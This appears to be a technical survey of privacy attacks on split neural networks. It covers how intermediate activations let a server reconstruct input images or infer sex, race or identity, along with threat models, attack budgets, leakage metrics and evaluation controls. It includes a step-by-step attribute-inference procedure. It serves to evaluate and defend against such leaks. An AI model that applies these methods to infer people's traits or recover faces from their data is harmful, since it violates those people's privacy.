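# Attribute inference and image reconstruction from the intermediate outputs of split neural networks

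## What a split network sends to the other party

In a split neural network, one party computes the first layers on its own data and sends the result to a second party, which computes the rest. The first party is typically the owner of a phone, a camera or a set of medical records. The raw data stays with its owner, but the second party may still be able to use the intermediate output to infer a person's sex, race or identity (attribute inference) or to rebuild a recognisable version of the original image (image reconstruction).

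The data owner runs the client part of the network, and the recipient runs the server part. The last layer of the client part is the cut layer, a term that *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) used for hospital networks. The cut layer's output is the activation, also called "smashed data", an "intermediate representation", an "embedding" or "features".

### One photograph, layer by layer

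As an example, a small convolutional network takes a colour photograph of a face, 64 pixels on each side, and decides whether the person is smiling. The network receives the photograph as an array of 64 × 64 × 3 numbers, with one value each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A convolutional layer slides small filters across this array. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by learned weights and adds up the results. Each filter therefore produces its own grid, called a feature map or channel, with high values wherever its pattern occurs. ReLU then sets negative values to zero, and max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 square, which halves the height and width. These three operations make up one block. With 3 × 3 filters, and a border of zeros so that the filters do not shrink the grid, the sizes are as follows.

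| Step | Who computes it | Height × width × channels | Count of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | client | 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 |
| Block 1: 32 filters, ReLU | client | 64 × 64 × 32 | 131,072 |
| Block 1: pooling | client | 32 × 32 × 32 | 32,768 |
| Block 2: 64 filters, ReLU | client | 32 × 32 × 64 | 65,536 |
| Block 2: pooling (the cut layer) | client | 16 × 16 × 64 | 16,384 |
| Block 3: 128 filters, ReLU | server | 16 × 16 × 128 | 32,768 |
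| Block 3: pooling | server | 8 × 8 × 128 | 8,192 |
| Final layer | server | 2 scores | 2 |

The client sends the server the activation at the cut layer, which is 16,384 numbers, and the server returns two scores, one for "smiling" and one for "not smiling". The activation contains a third more numbers than the photograph it replaces. It is laid out like the photograph. Each of its 16 × 16 positions holds 64 numbers computed from a patch of 10 × 10 pixels at the matching place in the face, and neighbouring patches start four pixels apart. The network is invented, but the cut is ordinary. In one experiment in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, He, Zhang and Lee (2019) cut LeNet-5, a small digit-reading network, after its second convolutional layer.

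Larger systems can send far more. *Feature Coding for Scalable Machine Vision* (Eimon, Merlos et al., 2025) describes a common design for object detection in which the client part outputs four grids at different resolutions, each with 256 channels. The finest grid usually has one position for every 4 × 4 pixels, so each position uses 256 numbers to represent 48 colour values. Many of those numbers may be redundant, so their count does not measure information. But in neither network is the cut layer so small that it must discard most of the image.

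Vision transformers, the other main family of image networks, send tokens. They divide the image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, which later layers update with information from the other tokens. A common configuration divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 16 × 16 pixel patches and gives each token 768 numbers. That makes 196 tokens and 150,528 numbers, exactly as many as the image contains. Tokens keep their places in the grid, so an attacker can treat them much like feature maps. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) does this, using one method to recover images from convolutional networks and from transformers such as Swin and SigLIP 2.

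### Three arrangements

The smile detector is an example of split inference, also called collaborative inference. Training is over, so the weights no longer change, and each photograph results in one activation sent to the other party and one answer returned.

Split learning divides the training as well. *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) sets out the procedure. The client runs its part of the network, *f*<sub>c</sub>, on the photograph *x* and sends the server the activation *z* = *f*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) and the correct label. The server runs its part, *f*<sub>s</sub>, on the activation to get a prediction *f*<sub>s</sub>(*z*), measures the error *L* against the label, and works backwards through its layers to the cut, adjusting their weights. This also produces the gradient ∂*L*/∂*z*, which shows how the error would change if each number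 in the activation rose slightly. The server sends this gradient back, and the client uses it to adjust its own layers. In the smile detector the gradient has the same 16 × 16 × 64 shape as the activation. By the chain rule, the two parties end up with the same weights as if one machine had trained the whole network.

When there are several clients, Gupta and Raskar have them take turns, and each client first fetches the client-part weights from the previous one. Sharing labels itself leaks private information when the labels are diagnoses, so Vepakomma and colleagues describe a U-shaped variant in which the last few layers also run on the client. The server then runs only the middle of the network and never receives a label. Training traffic differs from split-inference traffic in a way that matters to an eavesdropper, because the server receives activations of the same photographs on every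 pass through the data, from a client part that is still changing.

In vertical federated learning, several client parts feed one server part, and the parties hold different columns of data about the same people. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that assesses an applicant with help from a wearable-device company and a healthcare centre. Each helper runs its client part on its records of the applicant and sends the activation to the insurer. The insurer joins the activations end to end and feeds them to the server part. During training, it also sends each helper the gradient for that helper's activation. Every party has to take part at inference too, so the helpers keep sending activations after training ends. The same scheme can be used for images, as in *CausShield* (2026), where the parties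 hold different features of the same image samples. One party might have the left half of each face and another the right.

*A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak et al., 2025) uses "horizontal" for clients that hold the same kind of record about different patients, and "vertical" for clients that hold different information about the same customers, such as a bank and an online shop. A hospital consortium can therefore be horizontal even if it looks similar to a vertical arrangement.

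### Why people divide networks

The early case for split inference was about speed and battery life. *Neurosurgeon* (Kang, Hauswald and colleagues, 2017) timed AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, on a mobile processor and a server. Uploading one 152 KB photograph took about 870 milliseconds over 3G and 95 over Wi-Fi, while the server needed only 6 milliseconds to classify it. The paper then tested a cut after every layer. Convolutional layers enlarge the data and pooling layers shrink it, by up to 4.7 times, so cuts near the input did not save time. The fastest cut over Wi-Fi came after the last pooling layer and halved the total time compared with uploading the photograph. For speech and language networks, which have no pooling layers, the best place to cut was at the beginning or the end.

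Splitting the network also reduces the server's load. In a test reported in *Tiny, On-Device Decision Makers with the MiniConv Library* (2025), one server could handle about three times as many clients at the same delay when the devices did the early visual processing. Enough companies want to build such systems that MPEG, the standards group behind the common video formats, has drafted a standard for compressing activations in transit. The ballot on that draft opened on 9 May 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). Eimon and colleagues list shop and street cameras, connected cars and augmented-reality glasses among the intended uses.

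Split learning started from a different problem, which is that some institutions cannot share their data. Vepakomma and colleagues cite the American health-privacy law HIPAA, limited patient consent and distrust between institutions as reasons. They imagine a radiology centre and a pathology laboratory that could diagnose better together but cannot exchange files. Split learning also required less computation from each client in a comparison with 100 clients. Each used 0.15 teraflops, against 29.4 for ordinary federated learning, where every client trains the whole network and shares weight updates.

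### Where the belief in privacy came from

The phrase "without sharing raw patient data", from the title of Vepakomma and colleagues' paper, is literally true of all three arrangements, but it describes only what the client sends. People came to believe that these arrangements also limited what the recipient could learn about the data, though there was little support for this from the start.

Gupta and Raskar sketched one of the few early arguments that reconstruction should be "extremely challenging", without analyzing it rigorously. They reasoned that the server must know the client's weights to decode the activations. If the client part contains a fully connected layer with *N* neurons, those neurons can be arranged in any of *N*! orders without changing what the network computes. Testing every order of 4,096 neurons at one per second would take longer than the age of the universe.

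The arithmetic is right, but an attacker doesn't need to run that search. Someone who has a few thousand photographs and their activations can train a second network to reconstruct photographs from activations, and this works whatever order the neurons are in. Earlier in the same paper, Gupta and Raskar mention that others had inverted hand-designed image features very accurately. A year later, Zecheng He and colleagues mounted the first attacks on collaborative inference, some of which worked without the client's weights.

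Papers continued to describe split networks as private after the argument for that belief had failed. *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models in Health Informatics* (2023) credits split learning with a "lower risk of inversion" than federated learning, which is easy to misread as a claim that the risk is low. Zhao and colleagues correctly describe the activations as "not human-interpretable", but the recipient can analyze them with a computer. *Towards Large Model Feature Coding* (2026) lists data privacy among the benefits of sending activations and also warns that sending them enlarges the attack surface. Eimon and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that split inference "offers strong privacy" because features are sent instead of video; within a year, four of the six had published the image-recovery method of Perera and colleagues. The MiniConv paper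 more carefully states that keeping raw frames on the device may reduce exposure, and that any stronger claim needs either a training objective aimed at privacy or a test with an attacker who tries to reconstruct the input.

### Why an activation keeps so much of its input

Training adjusts a network's weights only to reduce the error of its final answer. For the smile detector, filters that pick out edges, shadows and changes of colour around the mouth reduce that error. The same filters slide over the whole picture, so they also trace the hairline, the glasses and the boundary between skin and background. These details do not help to detect a smile, but including them in the activation does not increase the error, because later layers can filter them out.

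The layers before the split discard some information. Pooling drops three values out of four, ReLU sets every negative value to zero, and, as Perera and colleagues point out, distinct local details can produce nearly the same activation. These losses are side effects and aren't directed at the details a person would want to hide. They are also small early in the network, because dozens of filters process each patch and capture overlapping information, so one filter's map often keeps what another's loses.

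The evidence for this came from researchers who were trying to understand networks rather than attack them. Methods for recovering a neural network's input from its output date back to the 1980s. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied the idea to modern image classifiers. Given only a layer's output, they searched for an image that would produce the same output and still look like a natural picture. On AlexNet, they found that the first few layers are "essentially an invertible code of the image", and that all the convolutional layers keep a photographically faithful version of it, though it becomes fuzzier with depth. From the fully connected layers, they recovered parts similar to those in the original image, but in the wrong places.

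Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a decoder for each layer of AlexNet. Such a decoder returns roughly the average of all natural images that could have produced the activation, so its output is sharp only where the activation determines the image's details. Their reconstructions from the convolutional layers closely resembled the originals. The error roughly doubled at the first fully connected layer, but they could still recover colours and rough outlines from the final class probabilities. Their reconstructions from the last pooling layer, where Kang and colleagues later found that splitting the network was fastest, also showed recognisable scenes.

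To estimate how much image information training for classification removes, they also retrained AlexNet's own layers together with the decoder, with reconstruction as the only goal. They could then recover the image almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer. The gap in reconstruction quality between the retrained network and the ordinary one is small in the early layers and grows wide in the late ones.

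In a privacy test, one method's failure to recover something does not show that it is gone. Mahendran and Vedaldi lost colour and position when reconstructing images from the deepest layers, but Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered both from the same kind of network. A correct detail in a reconstruction may also be a good guess by the decoder. When Dosovitskiy and Brox computed hand-designed features from grey images, their decoder still coloured the grass green and the sky blue because it had learned what grass and sky usually look like.

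Perera and colleagues treat inversion as a tool again, for example to let a guard see the scene that triggered a camera's alert. They remark that whether inversion is an attack or a service depends on who uses it.

The attacks in this report target a single input through the activation it produces. Model inversion, an older attack, instead recovers training data from a trained model's weights or outputs. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) marks the difference by using "feature inversion" for the recovery of inputs from activations. Membership inference reveals only whether a particular record was in the training set. A network could be safe against both model inversion and membership inference and still send out activations that an attacker can use to recover information about every new face.

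## Specifying the adversary, its budget and the measures of leakage

To test how much an activation reveals, an evaluator must first decide who the attacker is, what they know, what resources they have and what counts as success. A stranger who intercepts one activation from the smile detector has 16,384 numbers and no explanation of what they represent. The company that wrote the detector can run any photograph through the client part and train a decoder on the results.

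### Who receives the activation

The adversary is usually the party that runs the server's part of the network. He et al. trust the client's device but not the server, because the model's owner sets up the device but does not control the cloud server. Someone who breaks into the server sees the same activations as a dishonest operator. When a network is split across more than two parties, He et al. treat all the dishonest parties from some layer onwards as one attacker. In vertical federated learning, the adversary is typically the party that combines the activations, such as an insurer that assesses applicants.

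The evaluator also has to decide whether this party follows the protocol. He and colleagues assume that it does, as does *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks* (Titcombe, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2021). Such a server, called honest-but-curious, performs every computation correctly but also keeps and analyses the activations. The client cannot detect this, because nothing in the traffic changes.

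A malicious server also alters what it sends. This has little benefit for the attacker in split inference, where the client part is fixed and the server returns only an answer. In split learning, the server's gradients change the client part, so the server can send false gradients that train the client part to preserve more of the image. A test with an honest server does not cover this attack.

Attackers can also cooperate. Titcombe and colleagues allow for a data owner who colludes with the server. In Gupta and Raskar's procedure, each client copies the client part of the network from the previous client, so a single dishonest client can give the server all the weights.

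### What the adversary knows

He and colleagues distinguish three settings by what the attacker needs.

| Setting | Client part's weights | Ability to run inputs through the client part | Data like the client part's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | needed | not needed | not needed |
| Black-box | not needed | needed | useful, but not needed |
| Query-free | not needed | not needed | needed |

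The query-free adversary cannot query the client part, but in every version of this setting, He and colleagues give it data from the same distribution as the client part's training data. The adversary uses this data to build a substitute for the client part and then attacks the substitute.

White-box access is often the realistic assumption, even though it seems the most generous to the attacker. He et al. point out that model owners commonly download a trained model from the web and deploy it unchanged, so the attacker can download it too. The five networks that Perera et al. inverted, including ConvNeXt and DINOv3, are all public. A company that keeps its client part secret still has to install it on customers' devices, where a determined customer may be able to copy it. If the company that runs the server also wrote the app, it already has the weights.

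The word "black-box" can describe either an attacker or a method. Titcombe and colleagues call their attack black-box because it does not use the client part's weights. Perera and colleagues also withhold the architecture and the position of the cut. In *Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also take the term to mean that the attacker cannot compute gradients through the network. An attacker who has the weights can still use any black-box method, so a successful black-box attack is evidence that a system with a public client part is vulnerable. A failed one does not show that such a system is safe, because the attacker could have used the weights.

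### What the adversary can spend

The attack budget has four main parts: known pairs of inputs and activations, queries, auxiliary data and computing time.

A decoder learns from known pairs of inputs and intermediate outputs. A server can obtain these pairs from a colluding data owner or by signing up as a data owner itself, which is why Titcombe and colleagues recommend strict identity checks. In vertical federated learning, records that the attacker has corrupted can also provide such pairs. Titcombe and colleagues needed 5,000 pairs to reconstruct handwritten digits. *What Your Features Reveal* describes an attack on everyday photographs that used 4,096 images, less than 0.32% of the ImageNet training set.

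A query is one input of the attacker's choosing, run through the client part. Each query produces a new pair, so an attacker with unlimited queries can collect a pair for every image they have. Perera and colleagues ran 68,410 images through each network once and did not use the network again. Under a limit of 1,000 queries a day, collecting that many pairs would take about ten weeks, and collecting only 4,096 would take about four days.

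Auxiliary data is the attacker's own collection of images that resemble the victim's. Titcombe and colleagues tested how close the resemblance has to be by training a decoder on handwritten letters and using it on digits. The reconstructions were noisier than those from a decoder trained on digits, but each digit was still recognizable. The attacker may also download a generative model trained by someone else on a much larger collection. Perera and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public image generator, so their budget includes its training data as well as their own 68,410 images.

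An attacker may need computing time once, to train a model, or separately for each victim. Perera and colleagues' method took 56 hours to train on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, while the method from *What Your Features Reveal* took 103 hours in the same set-up. Once trained, either can process any number of new activations with little further computation. White-box methods often run a separate search for each image, so they are less practical for an attacker with many targets.

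An evaluator can state the whole budget in one sentence, such as "The adversary has white-box access, 5,000 photographs of other people, a public face generator and 60 hours on one graphics processor."

European data protection law also considers the adversary's means. Under recital 26 of the GDPR, reproduced by GDPR-Text, a person is identifiable if the controller or anyone else could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology. In *Breyer* (2016), quoted by Keller and Heckman (2025), the EU Court of Justice treated the risk as insignificant where identification was illegal or took disproportionate time, cost and manpower. In September 2025, the Court returned to the question in *EDPS v SRB*, which concerned pseudonymised comments that an EU banking agency had sent to the consultancy Deloitte. According to the Court's press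 release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person", because a recipient may be unable to identify anyone. *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), from Data Protection Report, adds that the recipient must be unable to do so even by cross-checking other information. However, the agency's duty to inform people did not depend on Deloitte's abilities, because the Court assessed that duty from the agency's point of view when it collected the data. The judgment did not concern neural networks, but by the same reasoning a server with the means to run a decoder and a face search may well hold personal data, and a hospital would have to tell patients about the transfer whether or not it does. The definition of personal data looks likely to survive the EU's current reform of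 its digital laws, since White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported in October 2026 that the member states had agreed to keep it.

### Comparing a reconstruction with the original

The simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between matching pixel values. For an original *x* and a reconstruction *x̂* with *n* values each,

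MSE = (1/*n*) Σ (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x̂*<sub>i</sub>)².

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same error in decibels, relative to the largest possible pixel value, MAX:

PSNR = 10 log<sub>10</sub>(MAX² / MSE).

If pixels run from 0 to 1 and the MSE is 0.01, the PSNR is 10 log<sub>10</sub>(1 / 0.01) = 20 dB. The typical error is about 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white. Halving the MSE adds about 3 dB. On the other common pixel scale, 0 to 255, the same reconstruction has an MSE of about 650, but its PSNR is still 20 dB.

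Published MSE and PSNR values do not always agree with this formula. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) lists an MSE of 0.010 with a PSNR of 17.0 dB, where the formula gives 20 dB. The other rows differ by about the same 3 dB, as if one column used half the error of the other. Averaging cannot explain this, because the average PSNR of a set of images is never lower than the PSNR of their average error. Differences in calculation can evidently be as large as the improvement of 1.5 to 4 dB that the paper reports over earlier attacks, so PSNR values are safe to compare only when the same code produced them.

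Both measures also include pixels that are easy to reconstruct. A reconstruction of a digit on a black background can score well because the background matches, so *LightSplit* (2026) adds scores for the foreground alone.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images by brightness, contrast and pattern, and averages the results. For one window,

SSIM = [(2*μ*<sub>x</sub>*μ*<sub>x̂</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub>)(2*σ*<sub>xx̂</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>)] / [(*μ*<sub>x</sub>² + *μ*<sub>x̂</sub>² + *c*<sub>1</sub>)(*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *σ*<sub>x̂</sub>² + *c*<sub>2</sub>)],

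where *μ* is a mean, *σ*² a variance, *σ*<sub>xx̂</sub> the covariance of the two windows, and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Unrelated ones score near 0, and negative values are possible.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a pretrained network and measures the distance between their activations at several layers, using weights that its developers fitted to people's judgements of similarity. A lower value means a closer match. LPIPS tolerates small shifts better than MSE. For example, a face that has moved two pixels to the left has a large pixel error but still looks the same.

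Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images. It summarises the network features of each set by a mean *m* and a covariance matrix *C*, and computes

FID = ‖*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>‖² + Tr(*C*<sub>1</sub> + *C*<sub>2</sub> − 2(*C*<sub>1</sub>*C*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>1/2</sup>),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. A low FID means that the reconstructions look like real photographs as a group. It does not depend on which reconstruction belongs to which original, so an attack that gave every victim someone else's face could still have an excellent FID.

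Feature distance is the distance between the activation the attacker received and the activation the reconstruction produces in the same client part. Perera and colleagues use the cosine distance, 1 − (*z* · *ẑ*) / (‖*z*‖‖*ẑ*‖). An attacker who can query the client part can compute this distance without the original image and use it to choose among candidate reconstructions. A small distance means only that the candidate is one of possibly many images consistent with the activation. An attack that searches for an image with a matching activation will also score well almost automatically.

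### Accuracy against realism

When an activation does not determine some detail, the guess with the lowest pixel error is usually unrealistic. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), given the activation. A decoder that always outputs grey (0.5) never matches the real pixel, but its mean squared error (MSE) is only 0.25. Picking black or white at random gives the correct value half the time and a squared error of 1 otherwise, for an MSE of 0.5.

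For whole images, the reconstruction with the lowest expected MSE is a blurred average of the images that fit the activation, like those from Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder. Drawing one of the fitting images at random gives a sharp picture but doubles the expected error, which lowers PSNR by 3 dB. Perera and colleagues call this the perception-distortion trade-off, a term from a 2018 paper by Blau and Michaeli.

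Because of this trade-off, an evaluator who looks only at PSNR can miss a large difference between attacks. When Perera and colleagues inverted ConvNeXt, their method had a PSNR of 20.78 dB and an earlier method called DO had 20.85 dB. But DO's FID was much worse, at 106 compared with 4.2 for theirs. CLIP, a general-purpose image classifier, gave the reconstruction and the original the same label for 24% of DO's images and 81% of theirs.

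### A convincing face of the wrong person

A generative prior makes reconstructions realistic by filling in details the activation doesn't determine. For example, the activation from an image of a face might determine the pose, hair and skin tone but not the exact shape of the nose. A face generator will still draw a sharp, plausible nose, and after enough such guesses the reconstruction shows a different person. It doesn't identify the victim, but it still exposes what the activation did determine, such as the hair colour.

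Automatic scoring can count a reconstruction as a success even when it doesn't resemble the target. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) examined attacks that recover training faces from a face classifier. Researchers usually count such an attack as successful if a second classifier, trained on the same people, identifies the reconstruction as the target. Ho and colleagues instead showed each reconstruction to Gemini 2.0, a multimodal language model, beside four real photographs of the target, and asked whether it was the same person. The success rate fell from 91% to 28% for one attack, and from 73% to 2% for another that used a generator trained on faces from museum art.

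When Ho and colleagues gave the second classifier photographs of unrelated people, each paired with a random target, it accepted fewer than 1%, so leniency alone does not explain why it accepted 89% of the reconstructions that Gemini had rejected. The attack adjusts an image until the first classifier identifies it as the target, which can introduce patterns that lead similar classifiers to do the same without making the face look more like the target. Gemini was mostly accurate in a check on real photographs, recognising 94% of matching pairs and wrongly accepting 4% of mismatched ones.

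These attacks start from a classifier's weights rather than an activation, so their error rates do not carry over to split networks. The mechanism could still apply wherever an attacker optimises an image against one network and the evaluator scores it with a similar one. *DiffMI* (2025) uses the usual remedy of measuring identity with face recognisers that were not used in the attack.

To measure the re-identification rate, the evaluator builds a gallery with one or more photographs of each of *N* people, gives a face recogniser each reconstruction, and counts how often the best match is the right person. Guessing succeeds 1 time in *N*, so a 10% rate is no better than chance with a gallery of ten people, but 1,000 times better with 10,000. The gallery should contain different photographs from the ones under attack, or the recogniser may match the lighting and background instead of the face.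 The evaluator can use the same rate when the client sends a sparse activation, with most of its values removed.

### Do these measures agree with people?

*Privacy Partitioning* (2018) justified SSIM as a measure of privacy by calling it "highly consistent" with human perception. The evidence for this came from image-quality datasets, but a friend can still be easy to recognise in a poor-quality picture.

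Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, tested the link directly. They attacked 14 classifiers on each of five datasets and had five annotators judge every reconstruction. For ordinary objects, the annotators named what they saw. For faces from the CelebA dataset, they saw the original and the reconstruction together and said whether both showed the same person. The researchers included mismatched pairs to catch annotators who said yes too readily.

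They then ranked the 14 classifiers by how much each one leaked, once according to the annotators and once according to each measure. They compared the rankings using Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of classifiers the same way and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. On CelebA, the absolute value of *τ* was 0.56 for PSNR, 0.53 for SSIM, 0.45 for LPIPS and 0.10 for FID. The sign is ignored because lower LPIPS and FID scores mean a closer match. PSNR ordered about 78% of the pairs as the annotators did, and FID about 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of objects, FID was the best of these measures at 0.56 and SSIM the worst at 0.29. No standard measure was reliable across all five datasets.

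Sun and colleagues also trained a network, SemSim, on the annotators' answers. It reached 0.69 on CelebA without training on any annotations from that dataset. However, they made their reconstructions from training gradients, and the errors may look different from the blur a decoder produces. The annotators also compared strangers' faces, and a relative or a face-recognition system might recognise more.

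*What Your Features Reveal* uses a vision-language model to judge reconstructions. The model describes the original and the reconstruction separately, then checks whether both descriptions identify the same object. This method suits street scenes and rooms but is too coarse for portraits, because two different men with beards could get the same description.

### Scoring attribute inference

Attribute inference needs only a count of correct answers, but the count means little without a baseline. The usual one is the share of the largest group, since an attacker can always guess that group without looking at the activation:

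gain = accuracy − share of the largest group.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 faces, 800 labelled "white" and 200 labelled "Black". An attacker who correctly labels 700 of the first group and 140 of the second has an accuracy of 84%, only 4 points higher than always guessing "white". Yet the attacker has identified 70% of the smaller group, while always guessing "white" identifies none of it. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates in each group, reflects this difference. It is 79% for the attacker and 50% for always guessing "white".

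A second baseline is an attacker who sees only the network's final answer. If the women in a dataset smile more often than the men, this attacker can guess a person's sex better than chance from the "smiling" score alone. Only the accuracy above this baseline comes from the rest of the activation.

### Controls

A reconstruction score also needs a baseline. Portraits in face datasets often have the same framing, so a blurred average face can resemble every original to some degree. To measure this effect, the evaluator trains the same attack on activations paired with the wrong photographs, so it can learn only what faces look like in general. If the real attack reaches 16 dB and the mismatched one reaches 15, the activations have contributed 1 dB. For re-identification, the evaluator can obtain a baseline by replacing the reconstructions with photographs of unrelated people, each paired with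 a random target, as Ho and colleagues did to test their second classifier.

The evaluator also needs to check that the attack works. Running it on an undefended network with an early cut, where reconstruction should be easy, exposes faulty code. The face recogniser's recognition rate on the original photographs is the highest that any reconstruction could be expected to reach. If a system has a defence, the evaluator has to train a new decoder against it, since one trained without the defence may fail simply because the activations have changed.

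The people in the test set must be absent from the decoder's training data. When a dataset contains several pictures of each person, splitting it at random by photograph is not enough, because the decoder can memorise a face from one picture and reproduce it for another. The test subjects must also be absent from the training data of any generative prior, which is harder to check. A public image generator may have been trained on thousands of pictures of a celebrity in the test set. Testing on photographs of private individuals avoids most of that problem. Ho and colleagues' results suggest how much the prior can matter. One attack on faces from CelebA succeeded 74% of the time with a generator trained on CelebA and 48% of the time with one trained on another collection.

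Finally, one run is not enough to evaluate an attack, because training a decoder from different random starting points gives different decoders, and a generative attack can produce a new image each time. Perera and colleagues draw five images per activation and report the average score. Reporting the best of the five would overstate the attack if the evaluator chose it by comparison with the original, which a real attacker does not have. Choosing by feature distance is fair if the attacker can query the client part. Averages over people can understate the risk, because a low average re-identification rate may hide a few people whom the attack identifies every time. Small tests are also imprecise. An attack that identifies none of 100 people could still have a true success rate of about 3%, or 30,000 people in a system with a million users.

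## Inferring sensitive attributes from activations

An attacker can train a classifier to predict a person's sex or race directly from the activation, without first reconstructing their photograph. Training the classifier usually takes less compute than reconstruction. Song and Shmatikov (2019) describe the procedure in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* and test it on seven datasets.

### The attack

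To learn the sex of people who use the smile detector, an attacker would:

1. collect photographs of other people and label each one "female" or "male";
2. run the photographs through the client part and keep each activation with its label;
3. train a classifier to predict the label from the activation;
4. give the classifier each activation that arrives from a user.

Step 2 requires black-box access, but no step requires the client part's weights. The photographs can come from a different dataset than the victims'. The company that runs the server part can often carry out all the steps unnoticed. In split learning, a malicious server can also steer training so that the client part exposes more information.

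### What a gender classifier reveals about race

Song and Shmatikov trained a small convolutional network to tell women from men in UTKFace, a set of about 23,000 face images labelled with age, gender and race. They then attacked the 64 activations of its last hidden layer. Their attack classifier had two hidden layers and was trained on a labelled set half the size of the network's own training set.

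The classifier named the right race for 62.18% of the test faces. Always guessing the most common race would have been right for 42.52%. The attack therefore achieved about a third of the possible improvement over guessing:

(62.18 − 42.52) / (100 − 42.52) ≈ 34%.

Results on other data were similar. In this table, the last column repeats the same calculation.

| Dataset | Network's task | Attribute | Guessing | Attack | Share of possible gain |
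|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | gender | race | 42.52% | 62.18% | 34% |
| FaceScrub | gender | identity | 1.42% | 33.65% | 33% |
| Places365 | indoors or outdoors | type of scene | 1.37% | 31.03% | 30% |
| PIPA | identity | whether two faces come from one photo | 68.50% | 87.95% | 62% |
| Health | mortality index | age range | 16.00% | 32.52% | 20% |

The FaceScrub result is the most striking because the network had learned only to separate women from men, yet its last layer still helped to identify one person among 500. However, the attacker already had labelled photographs of all 500 people, so the attack could not name a stranger. The reported rates for random guessing also look too high. Places365 had 200 images in each of 365 categories, so one guess would succeed 0.27% of the time and five guesses 1.37% of the time, which matches the figure in the table. FaceScrub averages about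 150 photographs per person out of 74,000, so 1.42% is also implausible for one guess. Both attacks may therefore have been counted as correct whenever the right answer was among the top five.

Song and Shmatikov use the term overlearning for this effect, in which a network trained for a simple task also learns to recognise things that are not part of the task. To test how far it goes, they trained the gender classifier on faces of a single race. The attack classifier, which was trained with labelled faces of four races, inferred race with 61.95% accuracy when the gender classifier had been trained only on white faces, 61.99% for Black faces, 60.85% for Asian faces and 60.81% for Indian faces. The network apparently does not need to be trained on faces of different races to produce features that reveal race.

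They also compared networks trained for gender with networks trained for the sensitive attribute, and found that the early layers learned very similar features, very early in training. On FaceScrub, even the late layers were similar. They conjecture that this is because varied training data pushes a network towards general features. A gender classifier trained on photographs of 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of photographs of 50 people.

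### Choosing the classifier and the labels

The simplest attack classifier is linear, meaning it multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. It can badly understate a leak. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tried to infer patients' sex, race and age from the outputs of six networks that match chest X-rays with text. They scored the attacks by AUC, which for sex is the chance that the classifier ranks a random patient of one sex above a random patient of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. For MedCLIP, a linear classifier reached only 0.59 on sex, but one with a single hidden layer reached 0.94. For MedImageInsight, the linear classifier scored 0.98 and the other 0.97. An evaluator who used only the linear classifier would have concluded that MedCLIP's outputs reveal little about sex.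 Two-dimensional plots of the outputs were even less informative, showing no clear separation by sex, race or age for any network.

The same problem affects tests of defences. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) applied LEACE, a method that edits a network's outputs so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen attribute from the data used to fit the edit. On RAD-DINO, an X-ray network, the edit lowered a linear classifier's AUC for sex from 0.998 to 0.683, but the AUC of a classifier with one hidden layer fell only from 0.998 to 0.994.

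More flexible classifiers need more labels, though. A linear classifier for one yes-or-no attribute has 16,384 weights on the smile detector's activation, while a hidden layer of 256 units would have 4.2 million. Even linear classifiers can have too many weights, as Krug and Stober (2025) found in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*. They used the layers of ordinary object classifiers to sort faces into 126 combinations of race, age and gender, with at most 128 faces per combination. This would have required 101 million weights on one early layer of ResNet-50, so they first shrank every feature map to 8 × 8 positions or fewer. When an attack succeeds on its training faces but fails on new ones, the attacker may have had too few labels. Repeating the attack with a quarter, half and all of the labels shows whether accuracy is still rising.

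How many labels to allow the attacker depends partly on the test's purpose. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020), which studies text, argues that with plenty of labels the attack is just supervised learning, and that the interesting attacker has 10 to 50 examples per class. With that few, its attack was 1.5 to 3 times as good as earlier methods at identifying who wrote a sentence. This limit is reasonable for an attribute that is hard to label, such as a rare illness. It is too low for sex, age or race, because anyone can download FairFace, whose training set has 86,744 faces labelled with all three.

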